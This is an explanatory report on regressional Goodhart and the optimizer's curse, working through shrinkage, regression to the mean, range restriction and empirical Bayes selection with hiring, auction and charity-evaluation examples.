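# Regressional Goodhart: how selecting on a noisy measure selects its errors

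## What regressional Goodhart claims and where the idea came from

Regressional Goodhart is a statistical effect that appears whenever someone ranks options by an imperfect measure and picks the top one. The top option is likely to be good, but it is also likely to owe part of its rank to a favourable measurement error, so it usually turns out worse than its score suggests. For example, if an employer hires the applicant with the highest grade point average (GPA) out of two hundred, the new hire is probably an able student, but probably also one whose exams fell on good days.

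In this example, GPA is the score, U, also called the proxy. The employer wants good job performance, which is the true value, V. The error, X, is the difference between them, so U = V + X. Selection pressure is how extreme a score must be for the employer to pick it. The employer applies little pressure by hiring anyone with a GPA above 3.0, and a lot by hiring only the applicant with the highest GPA out of two hundred.

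This report uses a few common statistical terms. The mean of a set of numbers is their average, and the standard deviation describes how far the numbers typically lie from it. If applicants' GPAs have a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, a GPA of 3.5 is unremarkable, while 3.8, two standard deviations above the mean, is rare. How rare it is depends on the shape of the distribution. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 68 per cent of cases lie within one standard deviation of the mean, about 95 per cent lie within two, and only about one in 740 lies more than three above it. Human heights follow this curve closely, but GPAs follow it only roughly because they are capped at 4.0. Correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. A correlation of 1 means that the second quantity can be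 calculated exactly from the first, and a correlation of 0 means that a straight line doesn't help predict it.

High scores tend to contain favourable errors even when the errors as a whole average zero. Suppose an employer who cares only about academic ability is choosing among 500 students. 400 of them deserve a GPA of 3.4 and 100 deserve 3.8, but luck moves each student's GPA up or down by 0.2 with equal chance. About 250 students then finish with a 3.6. About 200 of these are 3.4 students who had good luck, and 50 are 3.8 students who had bad luck, so their average true level is 3.48. A 3.6 therefore overstates a student's level by 0.12 on average, because four times as many students deserved a 3.4 as deserved a 3.8. About 50 students finish at the very top with a 4.0, and all of them deserve a 3.8. An employer who hires one of them is still hiring one of the best students available,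 even though the GPA overstates that student's level by 0.2.

### Two gaps between grades and job performance

Pretending that the employer cares only about academic ability left out the gap between academic ability and job performance. A GPA measures academic ability with error, because a transcript holds a few dozen grades, and illness, a lenient marker or a lucky exam question shifts some of them. More courses would reduce this error, and an endlessly long transcript would remove it, because good and bad luck tend to cancel over many grades. But more grades would not narrow the gap between academic ability and job performance, since somebody can master every course and still miss deadlines or handle customers badly.

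When V stands for job performance, X contains both gaps. If the finalists sat another exam of the same kind, their results would fall towards the average, but only by the amount that luck had contributed. The rest of the shortfall would appear in their job performance.

GPA and performance are also measured in different units, GPA in grade points and performance in sales figures or supervisors' ratings. Scott Garrabrant, who named the effect, deals with this by comparing percentiles. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), he writes that a typical member of the top few per cent by score has a lower true value than a typical member of the top few per cent by true value. This holds even if nobody meant the score as an estimate of the true value.

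### Galton's heights and Goodhart's remark

The statistical idea is much older than the name. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), the scientist Francis Galton compared the heights of 930 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to put them on the male scale, averaged each couple into a "mid-parent", and calculated how far each height was from the population mean of 68¼ inches. On average, the children deviated from that mean two-thirds as far as their mid-parent did. Parents who averaged three inches above the mean had children who averaged about two inches above it.

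Galton argued that a child inherits partly from remote forebears, whose average is that of the whole population, and that this dilutes the parents' peculiarity. Ancestry cannot fully explain regression, because the same table also showed it from sons to parents, who don't inherit height from their children. A man's mid-parent deviated, on average, only one-third as far from the mean as the man himself. (The fraction is smaller in this direction because an average of two people varies less than one person does. Together the two fractions imply a correlation of about 0.47.) Galton gave a better reason for this backward case, which also explains why the 3.6 group was full of lucky students: people of middling height are so numerous that a man of exceptional height is more likely to have ordinary parents than exceptional ones.

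Regression to the mean, as statisticians now call it, therefore appears when someone picks out the extreme cases on one of two imperfectly correlated measurements. It needs no biological mechanism. Galton added that parents were still a useful guide to their children's ability, because the children of a gifted couple were much more likely to be gifted than the children of a mediocre one.

The other half of the name comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money supply, using measures of it that had moved reliably with national income and hence with inflation. In Britain, a Bank of England study had found that equations predicting how much money people and firms hold were accurate enough to guide policy. Hacche re-examined those equations in light of newer experience in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* (1974). By 1975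 many such relationships had broken down. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control. The remark appears in his paper on the troubled results of the policy regime Britain adopted in 1971, which he reprinted in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). In *Goodhart’s law*, a short first-person account that a central-banking blog reposted in 2018, he describes it as "a humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. The version most people now repeat comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target.

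In Goodhart's account, each country tended to choose as its target the monetary measure that had looked most stable until then. Regression to the mean alone would make the chosen measure look less stable afterwards, but it would not normally make it do worse than the measures nobody had chosen. Yet Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme among the chosen targets. *Goodhart's law* attributes this to a change in behaviour, because people facing a new target have new incentives and the authorities want to be able to announce success.

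### Four mechanisms under one name

Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of advanced AI, published the taxonomy on the discussion forum LessWrong on 30 December 2017. Garrabrant's premise was that Goodhart's law covers at least four different ways a proxy fails when someone optimises for it. Garrabrant counts several older ideas as instances of the regressional kind, including regression to the mean and the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the prize.

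Garrabrant uses basketball as a running example. In the regressional case, height helps a player, but when the post appeared the best player was only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. Extremal Goodhart arises when very high scores occur only under unusual conditions, where the usual relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, had a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Causal Goodhart arises when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal, such as noticing that good players are tall and taking up basketball in order to grow. In adversarial Goodhart, other people manipulate the score for their own ends, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height.

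Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) turned the post into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, with more exact definitions. They imagine a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a metric, so the regulator admits every option whose metric reaches some threshold. The metric equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. An option that clears a high threshold will tend to have both a high goal value and high noise, so the regulator should expect the goal to fall short of the metric. They call this the simplest of the effects, and also the most fundamental because only an exact metric avoids it.

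In their scheme, regressional and extremal effects require only selection, whereas causal effects require the regulator to intervene in the world and adversarial effects require another agent. Garrabrant also gives a way to tell regressional from extremal effects. If score and true value follow a joint normal distribution without limits or breaks, extremal Goodhart disappears and regressional Goodhart remains.

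The gap between academic ability and job performance can create either a regressional or an extremal problem. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss metrics that depend on several causes, only some of which matter for the goal. For an employer, skill at sitting exams would be one of the causes that don't matter. If it varies among applicants the way the employer assumes ordinary error does, it adds to the noise and makes the regressional effect worse. If it has a differently shaped distribution, or if its effect on GPA changes at high values, so that the last few tenths come mostly from exam technique, the problem is extremal.

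A student who picks easy courses to raise a GPA is gaming the metric. Garrabrant classes this as adversarial because people learn which metric they will be judged by and act on it. A lucky exam result involves no such response, since it would have happened even if no employer had ever looked at a transcript. An easy course taken out of interest likewise contributes only ordinary error. Garrabrant suggests that an employer may be able to limit gaming by keeping the criterion secret, but secrecy does not reduce the error due to luck.

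### Whether the effect deserves the name

About two years after the taxonomy appeared, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, Grue_Slinky, argued in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that regressional Goodhart is not Goodhart's law. Suppose that height predicts basketball ability imperfectly but steadily, so that seven-footers are better on average than people of 6′3″, and that none of the other three mechanisms is at work. Someone who selects on height will miss the best player, but height was an imperfect guide before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a guide among the very tall. Goodhart's wording requires a collapse, and Strathern's requires the measure to stop being a good one, but neither has happened here. The example shows only that people cannot perfectly optimise what they cannot perfectly measure, which on this view hardly needs a law. Grue_Slinky would keep Goodhart's name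 for failures beyond this irreducible error.

The correlation between score and true value does weaken among top scorers. If the finalists' GPAs all lie between 3.9 and 4.0, their scores barely differ while luck varies as much as ever. Statisticians call this range restriction. Grue_Slinky concedes the point in a parenthesis but doubts that Garrabrant had it in mind. The 2018 paper comes closer to it, stating that an inexact metric must diverge from the goal in the tail, the far end of the distribution. In a reply to the post, Manheim referred Grue_Slinky to the paper for its clearer treatment of this pattern, which LessWrong writers call "tails come apart". Even when two quantities are strongly correlated, the case that ranks highest on one often doesn't rank highest on the other.

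Both sides are right, because they are talking about different quantities. In the standard normal model, an extra tenth of a grade point raises the expected true value by the same amount at 3.9 as at 3.2, so in that sense the score is as good a guide at the top as anywhere else. But among candidates with high scores, the score accounts for a smaller share of the differences in true value. The first quantity matters to an employer deciding whether to use GPA at all, and the second to one deciding how seriously to take the order of five finalists.

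The other answer is that the shortfall surprises people. An employer who knows that grades are imperfect may still take a 4.0 at face value. Grue_Slinky allows that people arguably don't intuitively expect the highest scorers on a measure to differ from those who are best at what it is meant to track. He also allows that it could be sensible to define the effect as more error than one naively expects, provided that people who use this definition spell it out.

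Grue_Slinky's objection is right about the history, and Garrabrant and Manheim largely grant it. Garrabrant names the adversarial mechanism as the main one behind the original law, and a footnote in their joint paper acknowledges that the categories in their taxonomy do not match the original discussions. Grue_Slinky disputes only what to call the effect, not whether it occurs.

Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart "by far the most benign" of the four mechanisms, but also the hardest to avoid, since it occurs whenever score and true value are not identical. He also argues that when no other mechanism is present, a chooser should still take the option with the highest score, because even if it is overrated, it is better in expectation than any option with a lower score. If so, the employer overestimates the new hire but still chooses the right person. The argument requires expected true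 value to rise with the score across all the options, as it did for the 500 students, whose scores were all equally subject to luck.

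## How much of a high score is error when all options are measured equally well

A simple model, which psychologists have long used for test scores, shows how fast expected true value rises with the score and how much of a high score is error. The model assumes that the true value V and the error X both follow normal distributions, and that the error averages zero and is independent of the true value. It also assumes that luck typically moves every applicant's GPA by the same amount. (If grades measured some applicants more precisely than others, the highest GPA could be the wrong choice.)

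### The shrinkage factor

The calculation uses variance, written Var, which is the square of the standard deviation. The variance of the sum of two independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so Var(U) = Var(V) + Var(X).

Suppose the variance of academic ability is three times the variance of exam luck. A student's distance from the average GPA then behaves like the sum of four independent pieces of equal variance, three from ability and one from luck. An employer who sees only the total has no reason to attribute more of it to one piece than to another, so each piece accounts for a quarter of it on average. If a student's GPA is 0.4 above the average, about 0.3 of that is likely to be ability and 0.1 luck.

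The same reasoning works for other ratios and leads to a general formula:

E[V | U = u] = μ + k(u − μ), where k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The left-hand side is the average true value of all options that score exactly u, and μ is the population average. The fraction k is the shrinkage factor, the share of a score's distance from the average that the employer should attribute to true value. The rest, (1 − k)(u − μ), is the expected error. Textbooks usually derive k as the slope of the line that best predicts V from U. That slope is the covariance of V and U divided by Var(U), and the covariance equals Var(V) because the error is independent of V.

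The GPAs from earlier have a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If luck has a standard deviation of 0.15, its variance is 0.0225 out of a total of 0.09, so k is 0.75. A student with a 3.8 then has an expected true level of 3.65, and a student with a 3.5 has one of about 3.43. Below the mean, the expected true level is higher than the GPA, so a student with a 2.6 has one of 2.75. Individual students' true levels vary around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 0.13 at every GPA.

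A GPA can need this correction even when it is an unbiased measure. Unbiased means that if a student whose true level is 3.65 could repeat the degree many times, the GPAs would average 3.65. But among students with a 3.8, as among those with a 3.6 in the earlier example, more were lucky than unlucky.

As long as ability varies, k is positive, so expected true value rises in a straight line with the score. Shrinking every applicant's distance from the mean by the same fraction changes the employer's forecasts but not the applicants' ranking. In this example, a graduate with a 3.8 is more able than one with a 3.7 about 66 per cent of the time, and more able than one with a 3.5 about 89 per cent of the time. Without other information, the employer does best by choosing the graduate with the higher GPA.

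### What happens as the number of options grows

An employer who considers more applicants applies more selection pressure, because the winner needs a more extreme score. Suppose V and X each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that k is one half and the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The average rises to 2.51 for 100 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. Multiplying these figures by 1.41 gives the winner's expected score, and half of that is the winner's expected true value.

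| Number of options | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value | Winner's expected error | Expected true value of the truly best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As the number of options grows from 10 to 1,000, the winner's error and true value both more than double, and error remains half of the score. An employer who takes scores at face value will therefore get a better employee from a larger pool but also be more disappointed.

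Both quantities grow slowly. The expected maximum has no exact general formula, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates it closely for up to 100 million normal draws: (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations. The logarithm of a logarithm grows very slowly as n increases. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, puts the expected maximum of ten billion draws at only about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean.

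The last column of the table shows what an employer with a perfect measure would get. An employer who chooses by the noisy score gets about 71 per cent of that, whatever the number of options, because the correlation between score and true value (the square root of k) is 0.71 in this example. With ten options, this employer gets 0.45 less true value than with a perfect measure. That loss is much smaller than the 1.09 by which the noisy score overstates the winner's true value.

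Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, name these two gaps. They study companies that test several versions of something, such as a web page, on randomly assigned customers and adopt the version with the best average result. The "selective winner's curse" is the winner's estimate minus its own true value, and "regret" is the true value of the truly best version minus that of the version adopted. They also define a "global winner's curse", which is the winner's estimate minus the true value of the truly best version. The selective curse minus the global curse always equals the regret. With ten options in the table, that is 1.09 − 0.64 = 0.45.

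Regret depends only on which option the company picks. Berman and colleagues simulated experiments with two versions and compared several ways of correcting the winner's estimate. The corrections often made forecasts more accurate, but to keep regret low, the researchers recommend using the uncorrected averages whenever the versions truly differ. If the versions are equally good, the choice doesn't affect regret.

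### Grades and performance on different scales

The usual way to compare GPA with job performance, despite their different units, is to express each as a number of standard deviations above or below its own mean. The expected standing on performance is then the standing on GPA multiplied by the correlation r between them. (The factor is r rather than k, which equals r², because true values vary less than scores. Measured in their own smaller standard deviation, they look further from the mean.)

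Suppose the correlation between GPA and performance is 0.3. Applicants in the top 1 per cent by GPA average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on GPA, but only about 0.8 above it on performance. That level of performance is still better than about 79 per cent of all applicants, but about one in five of this top group would perform worse than the average applicant.

If the employer instead took the top 10 per cent, those hired would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on GPA and 0.53 on performance. Tightening the cut-off from the top 10 per cent to the top 1 per cent raises GPA by 0.91 standard deviations and expected performance by 0.27. The stricter cut-off finds better employees, but an employer who expected performance to match grades would be more disappointed with them.

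Strict cut-offs also make GPA look less useful than it is. Among the top 10 per cent, GPAs have only about 0.41 times the standard deviation they have in the whole applicant pool. Call this ratio s. The correlation within the selected group is

r′ = rs / √(1 − r² + r²s²)

The numerator, rs, is the spread in performance that still goes along with GPA, down from r before selection. Under the square root, r²s² is the variance of that part, and 1 − r² is the variance of everything else that affects performance, which selection on GPA doesn't change. With r = 0.3 and s = 0.41, the correlation falls to about 0.13.

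This is the range restriction that came up in the dispute over the effect's name, and it misleads people who evaluate selection tests. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* reports, for example, that Austrian medical schools select students solely on an entrance examination. Every applicant has an examination score, but only admitted students can have later results to compare it with. A researcher who compares the two among admitted students will find a low correlation even if the examination worked well.

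The psychologist Cyril Burt called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people it admitted. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the phrase and criticizes the many studies that still report such correlations uncorrected and so reach disappointing conclusions about the tests. An employer can make the same mistake with existing staff. GPA may look almost worthless if it correlates with performance at 0.13 among people hired from the top tenth, even though the correlation among applicants was 0.3.

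The formula applies when the employer selected directly on GPA and the line and the scatter around it are the same throughout the range. If the employer selected on an interview correlated with GPA, the restriction is indirect and needs a different calculation.

### Why the top scorer is often not the best option

The applicant with the highest score is a better bet than any other single applicant, but often isn't the best in the pool. In the LessWrong post *Why the tails come apart*, the pseudonymous Thrasymachus (2014) explained how both can be true. Two correlated quantities usually form a tilted ellipse on a scatter plot, here with score on the horizontal axis and true value on the vertical. Unless the correlation is perfect, the ellipse has rounded ends, so the applicant furthest to the right, who has the highest score, lies a little below the applicant with the highest true value.

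Thrasymachus considers another explanation, that too much of a good thing does harm. For instance, very tall basketball players may lose agility. This would be extremal Goodhart in Garrabrant's taxonomy. Thrasymachus thinks such trade-offs are common but unlikely to explain every case, since the pattern appears almost everywhere. Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) gives the example of grip strength and arm strength, which are strongly correlated. The person with the strongest arm in the data is near the top for grip strength, but a couple of people have a stronger grip.

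To show that no trade-off is necessary, Thrasymachus imagines a world in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If ten people are four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, then by the post's rough count around 500 are three above it. Both groups have the same average conscientiousness, so the average person in the smaller group is richer. But the most conscientious of the 500 is about three standard deviations above the mean in that trait, while the most conscientious of the ten is only about 1.5 above it. Adding the two traits gives roughly 6 for the richest person in the larger group and 5.5 for the richest in the smaller one.

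The richest person therefore probably comes from the larger group, but nobody can tell in advance which of the 500 it is. If intelligence scores are all you have, the best bet on a single person is still someone from the smaller group. Thrasymachus likewise concludes that the top-rated charity is probably not the very best, but "your best bet remains your estimate".

The chance that the top scorer is also the best option depends on the correlation, r, and the number of options. With two options, the chance is exactly 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is two in three when r is 0.5. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* estimates it for larger groups by simulation. When r is 0.25, the top scorer is the best option about 18 per cent of the time with ten options and about 11 per cent with twenty. For the top scorer to be the best option half the time, r has to be about 0.70 with six options, 0.78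 with ten and 0.91 with a hundred.

The essay also states that the top scorer's chance of being the best option approaches 1/n, the chance for a random pick, as the number of options grows. But in its simulations, this chance falls more slowly than 1/n over the range tested. It is 1.8 times the random chance with ten options and 2.2 times with twenty.

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* warns against giving much weight to whether the top scorer is the best applicant. Even with a correlation of 0.9999, the top scorer in a large enough group won't be the best. An employer rarely needs the best applicant in the country, and the loss from hiring the second or third best may be small. The regret in the earlier table is a more useful guide because it measures how much the employer loses rather than how often the best applicant is missed.

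### The optimizer's curse

All the results so far assume normal distributions, but the tendency to overestimate the winner doesn't depend on that assumption. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, the practice of estimating each alternative's value and recommending the highest. They define an alternative's true value as what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would find. They show that someone who consistently picks the alternative with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average, even if every estimate is unbiased.

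In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) reprints their main examples and gives a short proof. Let A be the option with the highest estimate and B the option with the highest true value. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is at most as high as B's. A's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore greater than or equal to B's. B's error averages zero because the estimates don't affect which option is truly best, so A's error averages zero or more. The proof doesn't require normal distributions, equally precise estimates, or independent estimates.

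The size of the disappointment depends on such details. If three options have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The figure is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four, and 1.54 with ten. The errors in the earlier table had a standard deviation of 1, but the winner among ten had an error of only 1.09. The options in that table truly differed, so some winners came first because they were better.

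Smith and Winkler also considered three alternatives with evenly spaced true values. Their original figures for this case were wrong because of a simulation error, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives new ones. The table shows some of the corrected figures, with separation and disappointment both in standard deviations of the estimates.

| Separation between neighbouring alternatives | Disappointment as published | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best alternative |
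|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment still falls as the alternatives move apart, but much more slowly than the 2006 paper suggested. At a separation of 1.0 it is 0.54, about two and a half times the published 0.22, even though the analyst picks the right alternative 73 per cent of the time. Ben-Haim reproduces the 2006 figures without the correction.

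The table also shows that disappointment is a poor guide to the quality of a decision. In the first row, the overestimate is at its largest, but all three alternatives are equally good, so no choice is worse than another. At a separation of 1.0 the overestimate is smaller, but 27 per cent of the choices are wrong, and each wrong choice is at least one standard deviation worse than the best alternative.

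The disappointment is smaller when the alternatives share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of several plans for developing one oil field, which may all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is in the ground. If that estimate is too high, every plan looks better than it is, but none gains an advantage over the others.

They illustrate this with two equally good options. Each option's estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the analyst picks it. If the errors always coincide, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and the average disappointment is zero. Similarly, a university that marks all its students generously does not make its top-scoring graduate any luckier, although it may mislead an employer about the whole group.

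*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, stresses that the "curse" is an over-optimistic forecast rather than a bad decision. It describes a planner who faces many separate situations, picks the option with the higher estimated payoff in each, and then averages those estimates to value the whole plan. Each pick is the best one available, but the average is too high. Similarly, an employer who fills twenty posts and adds up the new hires' predicted performance would overestimate the total, because each winner's error tends to be favourable and so the errors don't cancel.

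Others had noticed parts of this before Smith and Winkler. In 1974 K. C. Brown pointed out that companies' revenue forecasts for the investment projects they adopt will look too optimistic, because they reject projects with low forecasts. In 1984 Harrison and March introduced the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between the result of a decision and what the decision-maker expected. Smith and Winkler used the term too, and their curse is the case where the average surprise is negative.

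### The winner's curse in auctions

The best-known relative of the optimizer's curse is the winner's curse in auctions. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, argued that it had caused oil companies' poor returns on offshore leases year after year. The oil under a given tract is worth roughly the same to every company, but each company estimates the amount separately. The company with the highest estimate tends to make the highest bid, so even if the estimates are right on average, the winner's is probably too high.

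Economists call this a common-value auction. The statistics are the same as for Smith and Winkler's equal alternatives, except that several bidders estimate one object instead of one analyst estimating several. If three companies bid for a tract, and their estimates have independent normal errors of the same size, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. The average overestimate grows with the number of bidders. The argument doesn't apply when people bid only according to their own tastes, as they might for a painting they intend to keep, because then there is no shared value for the winner to overestimate.

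*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani et al., 2025) treats the winner's curse, postdecision surprise and the optimizer's curse as names for one problem, and classes it as an instance of regression to the mean. A hiring manager who overestimates the best applicant may only be disappointed, but a bidder who overestimates a tract may pay more than it is worth. Bidders can avoid this by bidding far enough below their estimate to allow for the fact that, if they win, the estimate was probably too high. They often don't. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) describes systematic overbidding, with an expected loss, as one of the most robust findings about common-value auctions.

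An employer can suffer a similar loss when comparing the best applicant's score with something outside the applicant pool. Berman and colleagues discuss companies that already have a well-tested product and must decide whether the best new version improves on it enough to justify the cost of switching. Suppose an employer has ten applicants like those in the first table and could instead keep a current employee whose true value is known to be 1.5. The best applicant scores 2.18 on average but has an expected true value of only 1.09. An employer who took the score at face value would replace the current employee with someone who is probably worse. The ranking of the ten applicants is still correct, but their scores need shrinking before they are compared with the current employee's 1.5, which contains no error.

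## Why unequal precision can make the highest score the wrong choice

So far, we have assumed that luck changes every applicant's GPA by the same typical amount, so shrinking the GPAs doesn't change their ranking. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) treats this as the easy case, where selecting the top scores is best even if true values aren't normally distributed. But some applicants have taken more courses than others, and luck affects a GPA averaged over five courses far more than one averaged over forty.

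### A short transcript against a long one

Call the GPA that a student would reach over an endless run of courses the student's true average. Suppose true averages have a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and a student's grades in single courses vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 0.7. (In the previous section, 0.3 was the spread of the GPAs themselves, luck included.) Averaging n independent grades divides the error variance by n, so each applicant i has a separate shrinkage factor:

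kᵢ = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Xᵢ)) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49/nᵢ)

One applicant has a 4.0 over five courses, and another has a 3.8 over forty. Their shrinkage factors are 0.48 and 0.88. The first applicant's expected true average is 3.2 + 0.48 × 0.8, or about 3.58, and the second's is 3.2 + 0.88 × 0.6, or about 3.73. The applicant with the lower GPA is the better choice, with about a 73 per cent chance of having the higher true average.

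| Courses on the transcript | Shrinkage factor | Expected true average of a student with a 4.0 | GPA needed for an expected true average of 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 3.72 | 3.82 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 3.83 | 3.71 |
| 40 | 0.88 | 3.90 | 3.65 |

The last column shows how an employer could still use grades to choose by expected true value, with a higher cutoff for shorter transcripts. At five courses the cutoff is above 4.0, so no student with so short a record could meet it. (The normal model ignores the cap on grades, so the figures near 4.0 are approximate.) Below the mean, a short transcript is an advantage. A 2.6 over five courses implies an expected true average of 2.91, while a 2.7 over forty implies 2.76.

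An employer who distrusts short transcripts can also overcorrect, by ranking students on how certain it is that they are above average. A 3.5 over forty courses is 2.7 times its typical error above the mean, while a 4.0 over five courses is 2.6 times its typical error above the mean, because that error is larger. A significance test would therefore put the 3.5 first, although that student's expected true average, 3.46, is lower than the other student's. Henderson and Newton (2013), in *Making the cut*, describe both mistakes in large-scale rankings, where raw estimates tend to put poorly measured units at the top and significance tests tend to put well-measured ones there.

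The right choice also depends on what the employer wants. About 1 per cent of students in this example have a true average above 3.9. The applicant with the 4.0 has a 7 per cent chance of being one of them, compared with 5 per cent for the applicant with the 3.8, because a 4.0 based on five grades leaves more room for the student to be either exceptional or ordinary. The 3.8 is the better choice for an employer who wants the highest expected ability, but one who needs a single outstanding theorist and can easily part with a disappointing hire might reasonably gamble on the 4.0. Henderson and Newton's method, which tries to make the reported top list overlap as much as possible with the true one, penalizes poor measurement less than several common alternatives do.

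### What the wrong choice costs

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes. The programmes' true values, in lives saved per million dollars, followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50 for 15 well-measured programmes and 200 for the other 15. Because all the true values came from the same distribution, the poorly measured programmes were no better or worse on average.

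Over ten thousand runs, the programme with the highest estimate was a poorly measured one 93 per cent of the time. The evaluator was in effect choosing between the best-looking programme of each kind, and about 70 per cent of the time chose the worse of the two. The previous section's formulas explain why. The highest of 15 normal draws is, on average, 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, which gives these figures:

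| | Well-measured programmes | Poorly measured programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the estimates | 112 | 224 |
| Average estimate of the best-looking programme | 194 | 388 |
| Shrinkage factor | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average true value of the best-looking programme | 155 | 78 |

The poorly measured programme with the highest estimate appears twice as good as its well-measured rival, but on average it is half as good. In titotal's runs, an evaluator who ignored the poorly measured programmes saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the programme with the highest estimate.

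Multiplying each estimate by its shrinkage factor saved more lives than any of the other policies, including ignoring the poorly measured programmes. With this adjustment, the evaluator chose a well-measured programme about 90 per cent of the time and picked the better of the two finalists 75 per cent of the time. A poorly measured programme then needs an estimate four times as high as a well-measured one to rank equally. Occasionally one does have an estimate that high, and excluding the whole group would miss it.

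Poor measurement makes the top choice worse on average even when it affects every option equally. In a separate comparison, the evaluator chose from 30 programmes that were either all well measured or all poorly measured. The top choice saved about 181 lives per million dollars in the first case and about 85 in the second. Taking the highest estimate was the right decision in both cases, but the ranking was much less informative when the programmes were poorly measured. When the error spreads were instead evenly spaced from 1 to 200 across the 30 programmes, the top choice had a median estimate of 321 and a median true value of 111.

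Simulations like these show what follows from a set of assumptions, but not how often real choices satisfy them. The programmes' errors were normal and independent, and the simulated evaluator used the right correction factors because it knew the spreads of the errors and true values exactly. In practice, evaluators have to estimate these spreads. Both kinds of programme also had the same distribution of true values. titotal stresses that this matters because the shrinkage factor depends on the ratio between the spread of the errors and the spread of the true values. If one kind of programme has errors twice as large but true values that also vary twice as much, it needs no extra discount. An option can also be measured precisely without being good. For example, you can be nearly certain that buying yourself a games console will save no lives.

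### When the ranking barely changes

How much the ranking changes depends on how unequal the precision is. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) gives an example in which it hardly changes. The paper reviews empirical Bayes methods, which estimate the spread of true values from the noisy scores and use it to shrink each score. It applies these methods to elementary schools in North Carolina's Charlotte-Mecklenburg district. Each grade in each school gets its own score, which is its estimated effect on pupils' test results after allowing for their earlier results.

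Hull and Kolesár picked the top and bottom quarters of the 172 units, first by raw estimate and then by shrunken estimate. Only six units changed status, with three entering one of the two groups and three dropping out. Most of the estimates had similar precision, with typical errors between 0.04 and 0.07, while the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.11. These figures imply shrinkage factors of roughly 0.88 and 0.71, a much narrower gap than the 0.88 and 0.48 of the two transcripts.

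People often object that this kind of selection makes units with noisy estimates less likely to reach the top group. Hull and Kolesár reply that raw estimates make these units more likely to reach it, which others could consider equally unfair. An applicant with five courses could fairly object to facing a higher bar, but an applicant with forty could also fairly object to losing the job to someone who had a lucky term.

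The corrected ranking can also be wrong if the applicants come from groups with different means. In the transcript example, the correction shrank both applicants' GPAs towards the same mean of 3.2. Suppose instead that the five-course transcripts come from a selective one-term programme whose students have a mean true average of 3.6, with the same spread. The applicant with the 4.0 then has an expected true average of 3.6 + 0.48 × 0.4, or 3.79, and is the better choice.

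*Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (2022) examines this problem in data on economic mobility, with the aim of finding the neighbourhoods that give children the best prospects. Methods that allowed true values to vary with precision consistently selected neighbourhoods with more mobility than the standard correction did. The extra gain was often as large as the standard correction's gain over raw estimates, and sometimes several times as large. Hull and Kolesár cite a 2019 result by Mehta, who showed that raw estimates can select better than shrunken ones if the truly extreme cases are measured least precisely. For example, if a school system gives its best and worst teachers the smallest classes, standard shrinkage pulls those teachers' scores most strongly toward the average.

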